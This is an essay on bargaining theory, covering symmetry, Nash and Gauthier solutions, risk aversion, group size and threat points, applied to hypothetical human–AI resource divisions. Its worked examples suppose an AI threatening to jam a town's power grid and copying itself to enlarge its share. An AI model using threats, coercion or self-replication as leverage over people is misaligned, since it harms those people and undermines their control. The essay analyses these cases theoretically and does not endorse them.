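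In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) says the best argument for symmetry is that an equal split is the only one two rational players can expect to converge on. There are 9,999 ways to divide $100 in whole cents that leave both parties something, and the players could hardly converge on 80 and 20 by chance. They need some clue that singles out one division, and equality is a very good clue. If an experimenter strips away names, history and context, it may be the only one left. But the argument also shows the limits of symmetry, because in a richer setting other clues can single out a division, and only observation can show how often players choose equality. Clues compete even within mathematics, where Nash and Braithwaite both looked for a principled, unique answer and arrived at different formulas.

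A rule against using clues like the blackboard may be a sensible part of an ideal theory, but it does not follow from the requirement that each player choose a best response to the others. A player who ignores the blackboard while everyone else follows it will often end up with no agreement. Harsanyi's side can still insist that rational players ignore it, because nothing in the description of the problem makes it relevant. Harsanyi later added postulates about what players may rationally expect, separate from his postulates about individual choice.

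Insisting on symmetry can leave both parties worse off. Schelling discusses a game from a textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that has two good outcomes, each favouring one player. Luce and Raiffa reason that any argument for one outcome has a mirror image supporting the other, so it seems inevitable that both players lose. Schelling answers that a rational player can discipline himself to accept the smaller gain if some clue points to that outcome, since any clue that selects one of the two outcomes must favour somebody.

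A lopsided convention between humans and AI systems could therefore persist without either side making an error. If the first few agreements gave the AI systems 80% of the gains, both sides might expect the same split in the next one, and a human group that held out for half would be acting on a false expectation. This could happen even if the AI systems were not stronger. It would not make the split fair, and Schelling wanted theorists to admit both symmetry and asymmetry as possibilities.

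Schelling also criticised theorists for assuming that both players have the same moves. He compared this to a foot race among people who know they all run equally fast. Every race would end in a tie, so no one would have a reason to run. Real negotiations have something like a turnstile at the door. A player can leave but not come back, and its last offer stands. The first player to leave can make an offer in its own favour and force the other to accept it or get nothing. Even if the players toss a coin to decide who starts nearer the turnstile, the split is unequal. An AI that can draft and sign an offer in under a second would usually leave first.

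### Why a unique answer would have to be symmetric

One short argument from rationality to symmetry is valid. Suppose that a bargaining problem looks exactly the same when the two parties trade places, and that its description determines a single rational outcome. Trading places does not change the description, so it cannot change the outcome. But it does swap the parties' gains, so those gains must be equal.

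Schelling's example is meant to show that the description does not determine the outcome, because the blackboard is not part of the description. In 1990 the economist Robert Sugden objected to the other half of the premise, that there is a single rational outcome. He called this assumption the principle of rational determinacy and argued that it does not hold in every game. If Gauthier's bargainers must match their claims by a fixed final moment, any pair of claims that exactly uses up the surplus is an equilibrium. An 80–20 split and a 20–80 split are then both equilibria, and together they are symmetric. Equal treatment can therefore mean that either party might get $80, leaving the other with $20.

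### Gauthier's smallest concession

Gauthier relied on equal rationality in much the same way as Harsanyi. In *Morals by Agreement*, each person first claims their best possible gain and then gives up part of it. The fraction of the claim given up is the person's relative concession, and Gauthier's rule of minimax relative concession keeps the largest relative concession as small as possible.

Suppose a human town and an AI can carry out one of four joint projects, and cannot choose among the projects by lot. The figures are gains in utility over the disagreement point.

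| Project | Town's gain | AI's gain | Town's concession | AI's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 0% | 80% |
| B | 30 | 58 | 25% | 42% |
| C | 20 | 90 | 50% | 10% |
| D | 5 | 100 | 88% | 0% |

The town's claim is 40 and the AI's is 100. The largest concession is 80% under project A, 42% under B, 50% under C and 88% under D, so Gauthier's rule selects B, where it is smallest. If the town objected to conceding 25% under B, it would be asking the AI to accept project A and concede 80%. Gauthier thought that no rational person can expect another to make a concession they would refuse to make themselves.

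Nash's solution, however, is project C, since 20 × 90 is 1,800 and 30 × 58 is 1,740. Zeuthen's rule gives the same result. If the town proposes B and the AI proposes C, the town's risk limit is (30 − 20)/30, or 33%, and the AI's is (90 − 58)/90, or 36%, so the town, with the lower limit, has to give way. Gauthier also used a version of Zeuthen's principle, in which whoever would make the smaller relative concession must move. By his measure, the town would give up 50% of its claim by moving to C and the AI would give up 42% by moving to B, so the AI has to give way.

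Both theorists assume that the parties are equally rational and that whoever has less to concede should concede. They disagree about whether to measure a concession from the party's latest proposal or from its original claim. That choice determines whether the town gains 20 or 30, and equal rationality doesn't settle it. So even if symmetry were successfully defended, more than one rule would be consistent with it.

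Gauthier himself moved between them. By 1993 he had given up minimax relative concession and endorsed the Nash solution. In 2013, when he no longer treated the problem as one of bargaining, he proposed maximizing the smallest proportion of the potential gain that anyone receives. Whoever concedes 42% of a gain receives 58% of it, so this rule again selects project B if the baselines are the same. But his justification had changed. His fully rational agents now aim to treat one another as negotiating equals, and they keep their personal bargaining power from influencing how they cooperate. An AI with great bargaining power would need a reason to adopt that aim.

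### Thrasher's charge and Thoma's reply

Thrasher's objection that symmetry is a substantive constraint applies to Gauthier's theory and to every theory of justice built on the Nash solution. He argues that using symmetry to choose among the many possible equilibria defeats the purpose of such a theory, because the equality in the result then comes from a premise that a self-interested person has no reason to accept.

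An example Thrasher discusses shows that it can be misleading to assume that rational minds think alike. Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty by train and can get off at either of two stations. Moriarty wants to pick the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wants to pick a different one. If rationality required Holmes to choose a particular station, Moriarty, who is just as clever, would work that out too, so Holmes should choose the other one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern modelled the chase as a form of matching pennies, a game in which each player does best to choose at random. Two equally rational people may therefore be unable to predict each other's moves by asking what they would do themselves.

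Binmore, an economist who wanted to defend an egalitarian conclusion like Rawls's for agents "constrained only by rational self-interest", calls the underlying error the symmetry fallacy. Identical twins may well make the same choice, but neither can assume that changing their own choice would change the other's, so neither can choose for both.

Thoma accepts that contractarians need symmetry and argues that they can have it without a moral premise, if we are careful about what they are asking. They ask what rational agents would agree on if they deliberated about how to organise society, a hypothetical question that doesn't specify how the bargaining proceeds. As she reads him, Gauthier mostly leaves the procedure open. He does not settle whether people concede in turn or at the same time, or whether each round must bring a larger concession. He also assumes, almost in passing, that the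 parties lose nothing by continuing to bargain, so they don't face the fixed deadline that Sugden's objection depends on.

Her derivation turns on what the parties must believe at the moment they agree. It can be reconstructed like this:

1. Nobody has imposed a procedure. If one party would gain from speaking first or from setting a deadline, the other can bargain over that too.
2. Bargaining costs nothing and need never end. A rational party therefore agrees to a division only when it believes that it could not get more by continuing.
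3. The parties' positions are identical, so whatever one could achieve by continuing, the other could achieve as well.
4. Suppose the proposal is $80 for A and $20 for B. B can see that someone in exactly B's position is about to get $80. B then has no grounds for believing that $20 is the most B could get, and does not agree.

None of these premises refers to fairness, and the first two considerably weaken Schelling's example. A sign on the blackboard is useful to people who have to coordinate before midnight. Without that deadline, B loses nothing by refusing to go by the sign.

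The fourth step is still open to challenge. B might be convinced that A will never accept less than $80, and A might be convinced that B will eventually give in. These beliefs are consistent, and it isn't obvious that either is irrational just because the parties' positions are identical. If neither party loses anything by waiting, A has no more reason to come down to $50 than B has to accept $20, so they might negotiate forever. Thoma acknowledges a gap of this kind. She describes the beliefs that parties have when they reach agreement, but does not explain how those beliefs converge, and she has not shown that they could converge on only one division.

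Thoma has a good answer to the charge that contractarians can get symmetry only by tacitly assuming morality, but her answer does not give a party with real advantages a reason to care about the hypothetical bargain. A human population needs food and medicine during negotiations, while an AI might be able to wait for years or make the first binding offer. The bargain in her argument leaves out these differences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the social contract, most contractarians follow Hobbes in modelling a person's reasons as subjective, or at least as relative to that person. An AI with such reasons could accept every step of the proof and still prefer the agreement it can get under actual conditions.

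### When positions are identical

Even if we grant symmetry, much depends on which parties count as being in identical positions. Harsanyi illustrated complete symmetry with two firms that share a market and have the same costs, size, market conditions, capital and even personalities. Equal profits are very plausible in that case. The economist Rasmusen gets an exactly even split from a model of behaviour with no symmetry axiom. In this model, whoever has the bigger share loses more if bargaining breaks down and so has less incentive to be tough, which makes the shares more equal. But when he gives one side more bargaining strength, the split becomes uneven.

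A human population and an AI population differ on almost every item in Harsanyi's list. Humans cannot copy themselves, and they need a habitable environment whether or not there is a deal. They also disagree with one another about what they want, while thousands of AI systems might run on the same weights and have nearly the same preferences. Swapping the words "human" and "AI" in a full description of the two populations would make most of its details false, so the symmetry axiom does not apply to them. It fits two copies of the same model dividing something between themselves much better.

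A theorist can make the human and AI positions identical by leaving facts out of the description. In the electricity example, the two sides can divide 50 extra units however they like, and each values every unit equally. If the description includes only gains over the disagreement point, the parties are interchangeable, and symmetry and efficiency together give each side 25 units. This description omits, for example, why the humans started with 20 units and the AI with 30. Whoever omits such facts has decided that they don't matter to the division. The symmetry axiom cannot justify that decision, because it applies only after someone has chosen a description.

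A fuller description of the parties allows symmetric formulas that give very different divisions. Harsanyi's version of symmetry requires one formula for both parties, so that exchanging all their characteristics exchanges their shares. Dividing the surplus in proportion to computing power meets this requirement, since two parties with equal computing power would get equal gains. If the humans controlled 1% of the computing power, they would receive half a unit of the 50-unit surplus. A formula based on the number of individuals would be just as symmetric, but it would favour the humans until the AI systems made enough copies of themselves to outnumber them.

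## How utility scales and the count of parties change the shares

Every theorem so far, with or without the symmetry axiom, assumes a utility function for each party and a list of the parties. The rules of rational choice determine neither. A party can be cautious or bold without being irrational, and the rules don't determine whether a thousand copies of an AI count as one party or a thousand. Changing either input can reduce the humans' share from a half to almost nothing.

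### Caution lowers a party's share

Go back to the human and the AI dividing one unit of a resource, with nothing for either if they fail to agree. The AI's utility is still 1 − *h*, but let the human's utility be *h*^*a*, with *a* anywhere between 0 and 1. The Nash solution maximises *h*^*a* × (1 − *h*). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives

*a*/*h* = 1/(1 − *h*), and so *h* = *a*/(1 + *a*).

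A lower *a* means a more cautious human. The second column of the table gives the guaranteed amount the human would accept instead of a coin toss for the whole unit.

| *a* | Certain amount as good as the coin toss | Human's share, Nash | Human's share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

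Zeuthen's risk limits explain why the human's share falls. With *a* = 0.5 and an equal split, the human would accept up to about a 1% chance of breakdown to gain an extra hundredth of the unit, while the AI would accept about 2%, so the human concedes.

The same formula describes a human with linear utility whose bargaining power is *a* against the AI's 1, so nobody could tell from the shares alone whether the human is cautious or has less bargaining power.

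Caution of this kind often comes from need. A town's first units of electricity keep its water plant running and later ones add comfort, so its utility rises steeply and then flattens. For an AI that already controls enormous resources, one more unit is worth about as much as the last, so its utility is nearly linear. Scale invariance stops a solution from rewarding need, but need still affects the curvature of the town's utility, and that curvature reduces the town's share.

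This doesn't depend on the particular curve. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that replacing a bargainer with a more risk-averse one helps the opponent under both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, a theorem restated in Rausser and Simon's *Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (2016). "More risk-averse" means that the new utility function is *u* = φ(*u*₀), where *u*₀ is the old one and φ is increasing and strictly concave. We can prove the theorem for Nash's solution by setting both functions to 0 at disagreement. At the old agreement, the ratio *u*₀′/*u*₀ balances the opponent's. The new ratio, φ′(*u*₀)*u*₀′/φ(*u*₀), is smaller because a strictly concave curve through the origin is flatter at any point than the straight line from the origin to that point. The product of gains therefore rises if the agreement moves towards the opponent.

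The theorem is less robust than its fame suggests. Rausser and Simon show that one person can be more averse than another to every gamble except those that risk breakdown or something about as bad, and still be the tougher bargainer against everyone. Under Nash's solution, the humans are hurt by their fear of having no deal, and aversion to gambles among good outcomes doesn't affect how tough they are.

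Risk aversion can even help a party when a deal might leave it worse off than no deal, because a cautious party needs better terms before it will sign. Roth and Rothblum consider such deals in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (1982). Humans deciding whether to let an AI run their power grid might be in this position.

Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, raise a more basic problem, which is that attitudes to gambles affect the Nash agreement even when it is a certain division, as in the worked example. This happens because expected utility theory uses one curve to represent both a person's attitude to risk and how much extra money is worth to them given what they already have. The economist Menahem Yaari's alternative theory separates the two by making value linear in money and representing caution in how people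 weigh probabilities. If both parties are risk-averse in Yaari's sense, the Nash division is an equal split however cautious each one is. The penalty for caution therefore depends on Nash's assumption that expected utility theory is the right account of rational choice under risk.

A developer may also be able to choose an AI system's utility curve. If the AI's utility is (1 − *h*)^*b*, with *b* also between 0 and 1, the human's share becomes *a*/(*a* + *b*). A human and an AI that both have exponents of 0.5 would split the resource evenly. Retraining the AI to be risk-neutral (*b* = 1) would cut the human's share to a third, even though the human's wants and the resource had not changed.

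### Justice without comparisons

Scale invariance also applies when the stakes really change, not just when the same preferences are measured in different units. In an example from Volij and Winter, two people divide 50 poker chips worth one cent each. Then each chip becomes worth two cents to the second person. If both value money linearly, this doubles the second person's utilities, exactly as a change of units would, so the axiom requires the same division of chips in both cases. That may be reasonable, but the usual argument for the axiom, that arbitrary units shouldn't matter, does not support it.

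The economist Amartya Sen objected to using such a rule as a standard of justice. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), he pointed out that workers who would otherwise starve may agree to terrible wages, and that correctly predicting those wages does not show that they are desirable. In *The Mismarriage of Bargaining Theory and Distributive Justice* (1986), John Roemer objected to bargaining theory's welfarism, meaning that it considers only utilities. Theories of justice usually refer to needs, rights, or who owns and produced what, and no choice of axioms can recover those facts from utilities alone.

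In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti accepts that Nash's axioms were not criteria of fair arbitration but thinks Nash's solution is fair anyway. He relies on a weak principle, which Sen helped to develop, that an agreement is unjust if another feasible one would give more to both the better-off position and the worse-off position, regardless of who occupies each. In one of Mariotti's examples, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the two parties gains of 0.78 and 0.69, though gains of 0.73 and 0.80 are feasible. If the units are comparable, the alternative raises the better-off position from 0.78 to 0.80 and the worse-off position from 0.69 to 0.73.

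Nash's solution never fails in this way, because swapping two gains does not change their product. Mariotti proves that it is the only scale-invariant solution that never does. An arbitrator who doesn't know how the parties' units compare can therefore use it and be sure of avoiding this injustice, whatever the right units turn out to be.

This defence works only if the arbitrator knows nothing about how the parties' gains compare. Mariotti says that an arbitrator who knew that one man gained twice as much from playing the trumpet as another gained from playing the drums should use that knowledge. We can know that a town gains a great deal from clean water even if we cannot put a number on the gain.

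### Comparing a human's gain with an AI's

Dropping scale invariance allows for such knowledge, but then somebody has to compare utilities between parties. Jon Elster and Roemer, in a passage that Mariotti quotes, liken this to asking whether it rained when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a question that may have a true answer nobody can find out. They add that we need not doubt other minds' "essential similarity to our own". That similarity makes everyday comparisons between people possible. We judge that a hungry stranger gains more from a meal than a full one because we have been hungry ourselves, but we cannot take that similarity for granted with an AI system.

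Comparing a human with an AI would require some quantity that both have, and a rate for converting one party's amount into the other's. The reward numbers used in training don't solve this problem, because their unit is as arbitrary as that of any utility scale. In Sen's approach, people imagine being in each other's position with each other's preferences. A human can perhaps rank being a farmer with a farmer's tastes against being a sailor with a sailor's. It is much less clear how to rank having dinner as a human against having a larger computing budget as a language model, or what to do if the AI ranks them differently.

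The difficulty would remain even if we had more facts. Suppose we knew for certain that extra electricity would keep a hundred people warm, or would let an AI that feels nothing complete a thousand more of the tasks it consistently chooses to do. Someone who thinks only experience matters would value the AI's gain at zero, while someone who thinks satisfying preferences matters would value it above zero, possibly far above. Both have consistent preferences and agree on all the facts, but they disagree about what is valuable. Choosing any conversion rate requires taking a position on that question.

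Even an agreed rate doesn't determine the division. We can return to the 50 surplus units of electricity and assume that each side benefits in proportion to the units it receives.

| Good done by one unit, human : AI | Humans' part of the 50, Nash | Humans' part, equal gains | Humans' part, largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 1 | 25 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 : 1 | 25 | 25 | Any amount |
| 1 : 1,000 | 25 | 49.95 | 0 |

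Nash's solution ignores the comparison, and the other two rules draw opposite conclusions from it.

The last row corresponds to a possibility that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). They argue that some digital minds might benefit far more from resources than any human can, which could give them very strong moral claims. They think that ignoring such claims could be a moral catastrophe and that honouring them naively could be a disaster for humanity. Maximising the total would leave humans none of the surplus. Under equal gains, an AI a thousand times better at turning electricity into good would receive about a twentieth of a unit, and people defending the AI's claims would be unlikely to consider that fair.

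### What happens when people know the prizes

People who bargain generally compare their gains, even though theorists can decline to. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, tested this by having pairs of players divide 100 lottery tickets, each worth a 1% chance of winning that player's own cash prize. If they failed to agree, neither won anything. Each player could end up only with the prize or with nothing, so a player's utility was the chance of winning, however cautious that player was. Changing the size of one player's prize changed only the scale of that player's utility, so scale invariance required the division of tickets to stay the same.

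Each player played four games in random order, against different anonymous opponents, through computer terminals. In two games both prizes were $1. In the other two, player 1 stood to win $1.25 and player 2 $3.75. One game of each kind also capped player 2 at 60 tickets. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, while the members of eight other pairs knew only their own. Nash's solution predicts 50 tickets each in every game. Equal expected winnings would require a 75–25 split when the prizes differ, a gap of 50 tickets. A later paper, Roth and Malouf's *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (1982), gives the average number of tickets by which player 1 came out ahead:

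| Game | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1, player 2 capped | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75, player 2 capped | 21.6 | 2.5 |

Players who did not know each other's prizes divided the tickets almost exactly as Nash's solution predicts. When players knew that the prizes were unequal, the one with the smaller prize got roughly 67 tickets to the other's 33, about two thirds of the way to equal expected winnings. The sample was small, and agreements varied a lot among the pairs who knew (standard deviation 19 tickets), but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

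In another experiment in the 1982 paper, players divided chips worth one cent each to one player and three cents each to the other. Again they moved towards equal money if they knew both values. In some games each chip for player 2 used up two of player 1's, so scale invariance implied 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2. But players who did not know the money values typically settled on 50 chips each. They seem to have equalised the amounts they could both see, whether money or chips.

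Follow-up experiments that Roth and Schoumaker (1982) describe in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* make it hard to dismiss these results as muddle. In one, with prizes of $20 and $5, the outcome depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. When players had not been told what their opponents knew, their behaviour showed almost no departure from equilibrium, so few could have done better by acting differently. In another experiment, the prizes were in chips whose cash value was hidden from the opponent, and knowing the number of chips in the other player's prize made no significant difference. Humans might likewise concede nothing in response if an AI reported its gains in some internal unit.

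More recent evidence also counts against scale invariance. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020), 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, nearly all of them students, ran imaginary chicken farms. Pairs had five minutes to chat and make offers on how to divide 150 hens between their two farms. Across 12 versions of the problem, the agreements fitted efficiency, symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not scale invariance. An equal split of the money was the most common outcome. Some pairs chose it even when one of them would have earned more by refusing any deal, though this became rare once equality would have cost that person 62% or more of their disagreement payoff. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions predicted the agreements poorly.

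### One party or a hundred

Suppose that a human and *n* copies of an AI divide the unit, and that nothing happens unless they all agree. Each wants the unit for itself and values it linearly. Nash's solution for many parties maximises the product of everyone's gains. With equal claims, this gives everyone the same amount, so the human gets 1/(*n* + 1). The human gets half with one AI, 10% with nine copies, and 1% with 99 copies. If the 99 copies count as one party, the human's share returns to half.

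The copies get a large total share even if they don't each need a separate portion. Suppose they all have the same goal, such as using the electricity for a single research project. Each copy's gain is then the whole of 1 − *h*, and the product is *h*(1 − *h*)^99. It peaks at *h* = 1/100, so the human still gets 1%. The electricity has only two competing uses, but one gets 99 times the weight because 99 identical programs share that goal.

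Combining parties has the reverse effect, which surprised theorists when John Harsanyi pointed it out in 1977. If two humans and an AI bargain separately, each gets a third. If the humans form an alliance and bargain as one party, they get a quarter each, and the AI's share rises to half. This is called the joint-bargaining paradox. *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) attributes one explanation to Chae and Heidhues, which is that the members of an alliance give up their separate rights to talk for a single one.

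Vidal-Puga models the right to talk as the chance to make a proposal. In an example with three people, two of them get 1.135 each when all three bargain separately and 1.125 each when the pair acts as one ordinary party. If the pair keeps both members' chances to propose, each gets 1.167. So the paradox that the pair gets less by bargaining together disappears in his example when a group's chances to propose are proportional to its size.

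Real alliances often help their members by removing the other side's alternatives. The paradox arises most clearly where everybody's consent is necessary, so that each person can already block the deal alone. But if an AI needs a site for a power station and either of two towns can supply one, the towns can undercut each other until they get almost nothing. If they unite, the AI has no other site to turn to, and an equal split with it gives each town a quarter. Chae and Heidhues, in *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, likewise find that forming a coalition can be profitable outside pure bargaining situations. Before deciding whether to negotiate as one bloc, humans would therefore need to know whether the AI can do without some of them.

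Adding more axioms does not settle how much a group's size should count. *Bargaining among Groups* (Chae and Moulin, 2004) derives a family of solutions that all satisfy the same axioms, in which a group of *c* members has bargaining power proportional to *c*^α, where α can be any constant from zero upwards. Against 100 copies of an AI system, a single human with linear utility would get half if α is 0, 9% if α is 0.5, and 1% if α is 1. In the model in Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining*, a group's total share rises with the majority it needs to ratify a deal and does not depend on its size. A human side that required 90% approval would therefore do better than one that required 51%.

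Counting heads is usually uncontroversial among humans because people are distinct and slow to multiply. But if one human and one AI were to split something equally, and the AI started 98 more instances of itself just before the negotiation, the AI side's share would rise from 50% to 99% if every instance counted. Counting only the instances that existed on some earlier date would prevent this. Yet we don't refuse a child a claim because its parents decided to have it, so anyone who refuses a copy one needs to explain the difference. Shulman and Bostrom consider mass-produced digital minds, each with modest needs, whose combined claims could far exceed humanity's. Whether such minds have claims depends on their moral status, which consistent preferences alone don't establish. People who try to choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be face the same uncertainty, since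 they have to know how many of the possible people are copies.

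## Disagreement points and threats

Even when it is clear who the parties are and how they value each outcome, the division depends on what happens if they fail to agree. Go back to the 100 units of electricity that humans and an AI can produce together. Assume again that each side values every unit equally, and that either can hand units to the other. The humans' fallback is still 20 units, but the AI's is now 40. Agreement adds 40 units, each side gets its fallback plus half of that, and the split is 40 for the humans and 60 for the AI. In general,

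humans' share = (100 + humans' fallback − AI's fallback)/2.

Each extra unit in one side's fallback raises its share of the agreement by half a unit and lowers the other side's share by the same amount. The split therefore depends only on the gap between the fallbacks. Fallbacks of 20 and 40, 10 and 30, or 0 and 20 all give a 40–60 split, so a breakdown that would hurt both sides equally doesn't affect the shares, however severe the harm.

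A party can therefore get more without contributing anything extra to the project. It can raise its own fallback, as the humans would by building a reserve power station, or it can find a way to lower the other side's.

### Nash's threat game

In his 1950 paper on bargaining, Nash took the disagreement point as given. In 1953 he extended the theory to cases where the parties choose what will happen if they don't agree. *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (Mao, 1993) explains the model's two stages. Each party first chooses a threat and commits to it. Then each demands a certain utility, and if the demands are incompatible, both carry out their threats.

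Suppose the AI threatens to jam the humans' grid, which would lower the humans' fallback by 15 units, to 5, and the AI's by 5 units, to 35. The split becomes 35 for the humans and 65 for the AI, so the AI gains 5 units without jamming anything. The humans accept because 35 units is much better than 5.

The parties can find their best threats by working backwards from the second stage. The final shares will depend on the gap between the fallbacks, so the AI looks for the act that would put it furthest ahead of the humans, and the humans look for the act that would keep its lead smallest. Threatening an act that would take *x* units from the humans and *y* from the AI moves (*x* − *y*)/2 units to the AI. A threat helps the party making it when carrying it out would hurt the other party more. Wrecking the grid completely would take 20 units from the humans and 30 from the AI, so threatening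 it would lower the AI's share from 60 to 55.

The humans may also have a threat, such as cutting a cable. If they carried it out, they would lose 4 units and the AI 12, on top of any damage from the jamming. With both threats in place, the fallbacks are 1 and 23 and the split is 39–61, almost the same as before either side made a threat. But if talks broke down, the two sides would now have 24 units between them instead of 60. Nash's theory doesn't account for this risk because it assumes that fully informed rational parties always reach an agreement, whereas real negotiators sometimes fail by accident.

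In the first stage of Nash's threat game, one side's gain is the other's loss. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the game therefore has only one pair of equilibrium payoffs if the players may randomise. A similar argument works when utilities are curved and the parties cannot transfer utility directly. They must then compare the harm the threats would do to each side, using the rate at which a small change in the agreement would trade one side's utility for the other's.

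The weak point is the assumption that parties can commit to their threats. If bargaining fails, the AI loses 5 units and gains nothing by jamming the grid, so the humans may doubt that it would do so. Mao notes that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary. How to make such a threat credible is a separate problem, but later work has made the assumption less artificial.

Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts*, model a negotiation in which each side chooses an action, collects the resulting payoff and makes an offer in every period. Rational play alone does not determine the split. Abreu and Pearce then add a small chance that either party stubbornly follows a fixed strategy. As this chance shrinks, a rational party can guarantee itself almost exactly its share from Nash's threat game. It demands that share, refuses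 anything less, and carries out the threat that Nash recommends until the other side concedes, so the AI in the example would actually jam the grid while it waited.

In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) returned to the two-stage game and developed a suggestion Nash had made but not pursued about how to choose among its equilibria. They then applied the same reasoning to repeated games with contracts, where enforcing threats is much less of a problem.

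Neither result uses a premise about fairness. The disagreement point best supported by theories of rational play rewards what Rawls called threat advantage, which is a problem for the strong claim that rationality alone determines a fair division.

### Choosing a baseline

Theorists have proposed several other starting points. We can compare them by adding some history to the example and leaving out the humans' cable. If the two sides had never met, each would have 30 units. But the AI takes 10 units from the humans' grid without paying, so the humans' fallback is 20 and the AI's is 40. The humans also built the AI, so it would have nothing if they had never existed.

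| Baseline | Humans' fallback | AI's fallback | Split, humans–AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other side never existed | 30 | 0 | 65–35 |
| A law bans the taking and makes the AI pay 10 units of rent | 40 | 20 | 60–40 |
| The two sides never met | 30 | 30 | 50–50 |
| Nobody may gain by making others worse off | 30 | 30 | 50–50 |
| Each side does what suits it best without a deal | 20 | 40 | 40–60 |
| Each side makes its best threat | 5 | 35 | 35–65 |
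| Each side gets only what it can guarantee itself | 0 | 40 | 30–70 |

The two sides split the surplus equally in every row, but the humans' total ranges from 30 to 65 units because the baseline differs. Whoever chooses the baseline therefore settles much of the division before bargaining begins.

The table contains two versions of the no-interaction baseline that differ by 15 units, so the baseline is less neutral than it seems. If an AI contributes nothing because it would have nothing without its makers, then children contribute nothing either, because they would have nothing without their parents. Yet few people think this entitles parents to claim most of what their grown children earn. The "never met" version avoids that problem, but it is hard to apply to an AI that learned what it knows from human writing.

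A natural alternative is the non-cooperative equilibrium, a prediction of what would happen without a deal. Sometimes the best threats lead to the same outcome. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, describe two hot-dog vendors who can each go to the beach, with 200 customers, or the airport, with 80. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers if they go to the same place. Each does best at the beach whatever the other does, so without a deal they earn $300 and $100. Going to the beach is also each vendor's best threat. If they cooperate, the $3 vendor takes the beach and the other takes the airport, for a total of $680. Splitting the $280 gain equally gives them $440 and $240.

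In the electricity example the two baselines differ, since the AI would not jam the grid for its own sake. But the non-cooperative baseline is sensitive to small changes in the AI's preferences. Suppose the AI has another way to take power that also gives it 40 units but leaves the humans with only 5, and it is almost indifferent between the two methods. The humans' share is 40 units if the AI slightly prefers the milder method, but 32.5 if it slightly prefers the harsher one. A developer could therefore gain 7.5 units for the AI's side by giving the AI a slight preference for the harsher method.

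The guaranteed minimum is the most a party can secure whatever the other does. Using it as the disagreement point gives full weight to threats that nobody would want to carry out. The humans' guaranteed minimum is zero because the AI could wreck the grid, even though it would lose 30 units itself. The AI therefore benefits from a threat that would have backfired in Nash's threat game. Kalai and Kalai (2011) make this objection in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* with two games. In both, player 1 can leave each player with 2 or reduce player 2 to nothing. In the first, player 1 loses nothing by punishing player 2, and the threat game and the guaranteed minimum both give a 3–1 split. In the second, player 1 would lose a great deal by doing so. The guaranteed minimum still gives 3–1, but the threat game gives 2–2.

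Gauthier restricted what may count as a starting point. In *Morals by Agreement* he added a constraint missing from his story of the Purple People and the Greens, a proviso adapted from John Locke. It forbids people to better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. A person's position is worsened if they end up worse off than they could have expected to be had the other person been absent. In the example, the AI must give back the 10 units, and its ability to jam the grid does not count in its starting point. It may keep benefits that left the humans no worse off, such as what it learned from published books.

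Gauthier also tried to show that accepting the proviso is rational. He imagines masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves will go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides seem to gain, since the slaves escape the beatings and the masters no longer have to coerce them. But once the coercion has stopped, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving on terms that made sense only under threat of force. Someone who wants willing, lasting cooperation should therefore not start bargaining from a position gained by force.

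This argument works only if the stronger side gives up its means of coercion and depends on the weaker side's goodwill. An AI that could still jam the grid next year would not need the humans to comply willingly, and the Purple People do not need the Greens at all. The proviso is therefore still a moral premise for parties this strong.

The proviso also permits a good deal of inequality. If the two sides would have had 10 and 50 units without ever meeting, it allows a 30–70 split. Rawls would not have accepted this as a basis for justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later passage in which Rawls rejects division according to "de facto political power, or wealth, or native endowments" along with threat advantage. On that view, unequal fallbacks are a problem even if no one has made a threat.

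Legislators can set whatever baseline they want by assigning rights. This is useful in practice if someone can enforce those rights against the AI. But bargaining theory cannot justify choosing one set of rights over another.

### Rules meant to tame threats

Some theorists have tried to account for threats in the solution itself. The coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", comes from Kalai and Kalai and applies when two parties can make side payments. It splits any game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. In the cooperative part, both parties receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, each party's payoff is half of its lead over the other. The coco value adds the best result in the cooperative part to the value of the competitive part. In the electricity example, the cooperative part gives each side 50. The AI can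 secure a lead of 30 by threatening to jam the grid, so the competitive part transfers 15 from the humans to the AI.

The result is 35–65, the same as in Nash's threat game, and the two methods always agree when utility is transferable. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* traces this to the competitive part, where each side tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the approach to any number of parties in *Cooperative strategic games*, and their value also reflects the parties' ability to threaten one another.

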